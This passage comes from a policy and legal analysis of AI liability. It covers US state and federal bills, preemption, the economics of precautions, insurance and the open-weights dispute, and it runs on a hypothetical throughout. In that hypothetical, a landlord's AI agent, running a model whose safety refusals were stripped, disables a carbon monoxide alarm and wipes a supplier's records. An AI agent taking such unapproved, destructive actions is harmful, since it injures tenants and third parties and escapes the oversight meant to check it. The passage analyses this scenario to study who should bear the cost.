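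Under the bill, a deployer who materially and substantially changes a product, or intentionally misuses it contrary to an express warranty, can be liable in place of the developer. But the definition of a deployer excludes small businesses with fewer than 20 employees, so a landlord with one small block of flats would not be a deployer. He also would not be a developer if he used an open-source system without substantially modifying it, though he might be one if he stripped out the model's safety features himself. The tenant loses little from these exclusions, because the bill preserves ordinary negligence claims.

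Maryland usually bars claims by victims whose own carelessness contributed to their injury. House Bill 712 would replace that bar with a reduced award, so it would help a careless victim more than it would help her. If the landlord had been poisoned instead, the bill would let him recover some damages from a liable developer.

Several bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere would also let people sue over AI as a defective product, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. Some state proposals would make developers and deployers jointly liable. Others would protect companies that follow a recognised risk management framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. That protection would encourage companies to examine their models, but a company might qualify by carefully documenting that anyone can strip its model's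 safety features and then releasing the model anyway.

### The landlord's case under each law

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who would pay the tenant? | What must she prove? | Do open weights matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force | The same people as before | The same as before, but nobody can blame the AI's autonomy | No |
| California SB 942 | In force | Nobody under this law | She has no claim under it | Yes, for sites that host weights from 2027 |
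| Texas HB 149 | In force | Nobody under this law | She has no claim under it | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | The company, if the model was defective; the landlord, if he misused it or stands in for an absent developer | Carelessness or a defect, and perhaps an alternative design | There is no exemption, even for free releases |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill | The company, if the model was defective, with others jointly liable | A defect; the company must prove any substantial alteration | Yes; predictable stripping is no excuse |
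| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Model bill | Nobody, unless the harm reaches a threshold | Catastrophic harm and its cause | Yes, through the five-year clause |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October | Probably nobody, because the agent hacked no one | Recklessness, under Hawley's plan | Not directly |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Possibly the company | That the company's agent caused the harm | Perhaps, if an altered copy is no longer the company's agent |
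| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Mainly whoever is liable now | Mainly what existing law requires | Yes; a regulator could block a release |
| Maryland HB 712 | Introduced in February | The company, if careless; the landlord under ordinary negligence law | Carelessness, knowledge of the defect and an alternative design | Yes; easily modified systems can count as high-impact |
| Illinois bills | Proposals | A developer, a deployer or both | Usually a defect or an inadequate warning | Depends on the bill |

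### Would Congress override state law?

A federal statute could also leave the tenant worse off because her existing claims all arise under state law. When Congress *preempts* state law, the federal rule replaces it, sometimes without providing another remedy.

The White House prefers existing liability law and voluntary commitments to new federal duties. In September 2026, AI executives signed a statement of safety values at the White House that included the sentence "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Roll Call reports that President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". A victim cannot sue on a moral commitment, so under this approach her compensation depends on how courts apply existing liability law.

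Lawyers disagree about how well the courts would handle these cases without new statutes. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, as saying that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Washington is deadlocked. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Both could be right about the landlord's case, because the negligence claim against the landlord is strong and the strict liability claim against the company is weak.

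In a December 2025 executive order, the White House told the Justice Department to challenge in court some state laws written specifically for AI. In March 2026, it recommended that Congress preserve states' general laws but stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. A company sued over a model stripped of its safety features would surely rely on such a rule. The tenant would reply that damages are compensation rather than a penalty, and that she is suing over the company's own design.

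Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers and override certain state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). But Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act bill sets direction for future US AI regulation* (2026) notes that the bill would leave the common law in place, contrary to what people expected from the executive order. The bill would also end websites' protection under Section 230, which could make sites that host stripped models liable.

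In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws, while giving AI firms a duty of care. By December, support for overriding state laws had weakened. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would displace stronger state laws, and neither would the *AI LEAD Act*.

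If Congress preempts state law, the tenant's claim against the company could depend on the statute's exact wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a ban on state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked injured patients' negligence and strict liability claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety equipment did not stop a man from suing over his wife's death, partly because the same statute expressly preserved common-law liability.

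## Which allocation of liability would prevent the most harm?

Courts usually ask who was at fault for an accident. Economists take a different approach, which Guido Calabresi, who later wrote the *Liriano* opinion as a judge, developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed placing the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

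Which party is the cheapest avoider depends on the loss. The heating supplier could have protected its records with a nightly backup, probably for less than anyone else would have spent. The tenant could have bought a second carbon monoxide alarm, but she had no reason to think she needed one.

The approach works less well when the cheapest avoider is *judgment-proof*, meaning too poor, too hidden or too far away to be made to pay damages. A landlord with $100,000 in assets loses the same amount whether a court orders him to pay $100,000 or $1 million, so the threat of the larger award doesn't make him more careful. An anonymous publisher of stripped models may not fear an award at all.

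### Ten thousand landlords

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 landlords run stripped copies of the company's model in agents that can reach carbon monoxide alarms. Each landlord has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of poisoning a tenant, and each poisoning does $1 million of harm. That makes ten injuries and $10 million of harm in an average year. Any one of these precautions would prevent all ten:

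| Party | Precaution | Cost per year | Most it can pay in damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each landlord | Reads the agent's plan before every job | $200, or $2 million for all 10,000 | $100,000 |
| Volunteer maintainers | Lock approval on for safety equipment | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Model developer | Trains refusals that nobody can strip | $6 million | Whatever it owes |

Nobody yet knows how to train such refusals, so the example begins with a better case for developer liability than the real one.

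If only the landlords are liable, a landlord who doesn't read the plans saves $200 and takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100,000, which costs him $100 on average, so he doesn't read them. Reading them would be worthwhile only if he had more than $200,000 to lose. Ten tenants suffer a total of $10 million of harm and collect $1 million.

The volunteers' precaution is the cheapest, but they don't have the $500,000 it requires. If they were liable, they would be more likely to close the project. A strictly liable developer would spend $6 million on its precaution to avoid paying $10 million, and nobody would get hurt. The law should therefore hold the developer liable here, even though its precaution costs the most.

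That answer changes with the assumptions. In the first three rows below, the dollar figures add the cost of precautions to the cost of injuries:

| Assumptions | Only landlords liable | Developer strictly liable | Developer liable only if careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Ten injuries, $10 million | No injuries, $6 million | No injuries, $6 million |
| Landlords can pay in full | No injuries, $2 million | No injuries, $6 million | No injuries, $6 million |
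| Landlords are poor and the developer's precaution works half the time | Ten injuries, $10 million | Ten injuries, $10 million | Ten injuries, $10 million |
| The same, but the release is also worth $50 million a year, of which the developer earns $8 million | Release continues, net gain of $40 million | Developer withdraws the model, no gain | Release continues, net gain of $40 million |

When the precaution works only half the time, the developer would have to spend $6 million to prevent $5 million of harm. Paying damages is cheaper, so strict liability compensates the tenants without preventing any injuries. A developer liable only for carelessness would owe them nothing, because it is not careless to skip a precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent.

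The last row adds benefits the developer can't charge for, such as those to hospitals and researchers who use the weights for free. A strictly liable developer would pay $10 million in damages to earn $8 million, so it would stop publishing. Society would lose $50 million of benefits to avoid $10 million of harm.

The number of landlords who strip the model also matters, because the developer's cost is fixed while the landlords' total cost grows with each landlord. With fewer than 6,000 landlords, a fully effective developer precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. With more than 30,000, the precaution costs less than having all of them read their agents' plans.

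A mixed rule, under which the developer owes only what a landlord cannot pay, does better than either kind of strict liability in the first two rows. With poor landlords, the developer would owe $9 million, so it would still spend the $6 million. With solvent landlords, it would owe nothing, and the landlords would prevent the injuries for $2 million.

A liable developer might also solve the problem more cheaply by paying the volunteers $500,000 to build their lock. That would prevent every injury in all four rows and keep the model available. Liability can therefore be useful even when the liable company has no good precaution of its own, provided it can pay someone who does. In practice, though, a popular model runs in many frameworks, and twelve locks at $500,000 each would use up the $6 million. A determined landlord could also delete the lock.

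### Should developers pay without proof of carelessness?

Gabriel Weil, who wants developers to bear more of the cost of AI accidents, thinks negligence law misses some of the worst dangers. Ramakrishnan quotes his argument that these dangers can arise from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If no known precaution would have helped, Weil argues, a court can't call the developer careless for not taking one. A victim who proves that the developer tested too little must also show that more testing would have prevented her injury, which is hard when nobody can trace how the model works. Weil would use grants, tax credits and prizes to reward developers for benefits they can't charge for.

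Ramakrishnan, who thinks a release can itself be careless, replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. He also doubts that subsidies would work. A company that had to pay whenever someone misused information about drug dosages would train its model to avoid the subject, however large a general subsidy it received. Only a subsidy for that specific ability would change the company's decision, and no government is likely to administer thousands of such subsidies.

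His objection is weaker when applied to whether developers publish weights. In the last row of the example, a grant of just over $2 million, paid only if the developer published, would keep the model available. But the government would have to know the figures, and the developer would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

In Ramakrishnan's example of a modified model, a university gets a company's weights and carelessly retrains them to diagnose rare diseases. He would hold the university liable for a wrong diagnosis, but not the company, unless the company had reason to distrust the university. He argues that people can modify a general-purpose model in so many ways that its developer can't foresee them all or easily insure against them. This is a good argument about unusual modifications, but a developer can foresee that somebody will strip the refusals. Ramakrishnan also rejects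 the opposite extreme of never holding developers liable for what others do with their models.

He is open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions, but only as a supplement to negligence. Strict product liability alone would not cover harm from stolen weights, models that a company uses internally, or many free releases.

A general rule of strict liability would cover the tenant, but one limited to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen, would not, because switching off an alarm is an ordinary ability. Neither rule would necessarily help the supplier, whose loss is purely financial. The supplier might do better under Ramakrishnan's approach, in which courts would let victims recover financial losses when a careless developer's model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. An employee who deliberately wiped a supplier's records would be committing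 such a wrong. The supplier would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can be judgment-proof too, if the harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety plans:

| Cost of the plan | Remaining risk | Developer's own expected loss | Everyone's expected loss |
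|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

The last two columns follow from his figures. Because the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, the $50 million plan saves it only $25 million under strict liability, but costs it an extra $40 million. It therefore chooses the cheapest plan, even though the $50 million plan would reduce everyone's expected loss by $1 billion.

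A negligence rule gives the developer a further reason to spend on precautions, because a careful developer may owe nothing. If a jury would accept the $50 million plan as reasonable care, that plan costs the developer less than the $10 million plan, which comes to $60 million once the risk of bankruptcy is included. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the $200 million plan, but on these figures the incentive is too weak. Even if a jury would accept nothing less, a purely self-interested developer would choose the $10 million plan and risk bankruptcy.

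Liability can increase the risk of further harm after a disaster. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may rush out a risky new model to try to earn enough to survive.

These limits are a problem for officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who thinks existing liability law would be more effective than new rules, Eastland reports. Ramakrishnan himself suggested in 2024 that detailed AI regulation might be premature. Because dangerous abilities have begun to emerge, he now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and independent parties to check that they do. He also suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that fail to look for and disclose harm, and personal liability for directors after some catastrophes.

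### Duties that apply before an accident

Regulation is attractive when the people creating a risk could never pay damages, because a regulator can still require them to take precautions. But the regulator has to find them first. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified from others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows customers to modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues still found surprisingly few verified cases of a downstream modification causing harm, perhaps because the causal link is hard to prove.

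For now, Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers, along with some binding duties on original developers to reduce the risks of modification. They would add narrow duties on modifiers only if the modification is likely to create an unacceptable risk and the new duties would add something useful to the original developer's.

This order makes sense for a hosted model, whose provider can restrict what customers do to it. It achieves less for open weights, because a duty to prevent stripping doesn't give a developer a way to prevent it. Duties on modifiers could cover the stranger who stripped the safety features from the landlord's copy, but a regulator may have as much trouble identifying that stranger as the tenant would. Regulation would also leave both the tenant and the supplier to seek compensation elsewhere.

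### Contracts instead of lawsuits

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, worries that tort law would stifle the American software industry. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that a "liability wall" has protected the industry as it grew, because developers disclaim responsibility by contract and courts have struggled to define careful programming. He expects this protection to weaken for AI whether or not legislatures act, so he doesn't recommend simply defending it. One compromise he considers would protect companies that follow recognised best practices.

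More ambitiously, he proposes that AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. A florist might get generous protection from the AI company, while a hospital, whose use is riskier, would get less. The contract could also provide compensation for outsiders, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. In return, the company would be shielded from tort claims.

Ball's system suits a business that buys an agent from a company, since both sides can price the risk. But the landlord downloaded a free model, perhaps from a stranger, so there would be no negotiation that could protect the tenant. Even with a commercial agent, her compensation would depend on a contract between two parties who both save money by leaving her out. Mandatory minimum terms could fix that, but lawmakers would then have to decide who pays her and how much, which tort law already does.

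The supplier might benefit more, because a party can promise by contract to cover an outsider's financial losses. But this would also require the landlord to have such a contract.

### The fight over open weights

The benefits of free models became a political issue in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs.

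Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and OpenClaw. They argue that open weights lower prices, keep customers from depending on one provider, and let outsiders find and fix weaknesses. They also concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. If so, a developer has to take most of its precautions before release.

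Many signatories have money at stake. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that Nvidia sells chips to everyone and that Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models and would gain from restrictions on free competitors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting such restrictions in a reply on Anthropic's website. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop criminals. But he disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He warned that a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety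 testing before release.

The two sides agree that free models produce large benefits, and the signatories also praise rigorous evaluation. The two sides disagree mainly about how dangerous the most capable open models are, and whether the law should require developers to determine this before release. Neither side addresses who should compensate victims. The tests Amodei proposes cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, so they would probably not have prevented the tenant's poisoning. The approval schemes before Congress probably would not have prevented it either.

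### Would insurance pay?

Liability insurance can pay damages that a landlord couldn't afford. Standard American business liability policies exclude most pollution claims, but they usually make an exception for fumes from a building's own heating equipment. The tenant's injury could therefore be covered, unless the policy also excludes claims involving AI.

Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, including one that applies to bodily injury. If the landlord's policy had that exclusion, his insurer would cite it because his AI agent ran on a generative model. The tenant could answer that the boiler leak and the disabled alarm were ordinary maintenance failures, but a broadly worded exclusion might still apply.

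Some insurers sell specialist AI cover, often after assessing the system. If a landlord insured an intact agent and then installed a stripped model, the insurer could refuse to pay because it had never assessed that model or because he had concealed the change. An insurer that knowingly covered a stripped agent would probably charge a high premium or require strict limits on what the agent could access.

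The supplier is even less likely to collect from the landlord's liability policy, because standard policies exclude the loss of electronic data. The supplier's own cyber policy might pay to restore the records. That would fit the economic approach reasonably well, since an insurer can require the supplier to keep backups.

Compulsory insurance would help the tenant most if lawmakers required it for renting out homes rather than for using AI, because a landlord can hide software more easily than a building. Since 2022, New Jersey has required owners of rental homes to carry liability insurance, generally at least $500,000. In the example, a tenant would then recover half her loss instead of a tenth, provided the state did not allow insurers to exclude AI.

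Whether insurance would also prevent injuries depends on the premiums. Full cover for a careless landlord in the example would cost about $1,000 a year, before the insurer's expenses. If the insurer charged careful landlords almost nothing, each landlord would save money by spending $200 to read the agent's plans. If it charged every landlord the same, none would have that incentive. An insurer can't easily check whether a landlord reads the plans, but it can check whether the landlord's framework prevents him from turning off the approval requirement for actions involving alarms. Insurers could also pay the volunteers to build this lock, which would cost $50 per landlord.

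In 2020, the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for AI. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury, and up to €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The plan, which the European Commission never adopted, might have helped a supplier as well as a tenant, but only if the agent counted as high-risk. An agent managing a few flats probably would not have.

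Ball suggests collective insurance for disasters too large for any one company to cover. The model is the American nuclear industry, in which reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of accidents that exceed it. Such a pool would need a list of members, so it could include the biggest developers but could hardly include every hobbyist who modifies a model. It also would not pay for smaller harms, such as the poisoning of one tenant.

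A compensation fund could pay the tenant even if everyone responsible was bankrupt or anonymous. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a tax on each dose. An AI fund would have to raise its money differently, because model weights released for free involve no sale to tax. A levy on developers' revenue would work, but if it didn't vary with risk, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one with the same revenue.

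Ramakrishnan sees a case for public compensation, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment, but he doubts that it should depend on winning a tort claim or be limited to injuries caused by AI. A tenant poisoned because a human caretaker forgot to replace the alarm's battery needs the same medical care as one poisoned because of an AI. Funds for personal injuries would not cover the supplier's losses, so it would still have to rely on its contract, insurance and backups.
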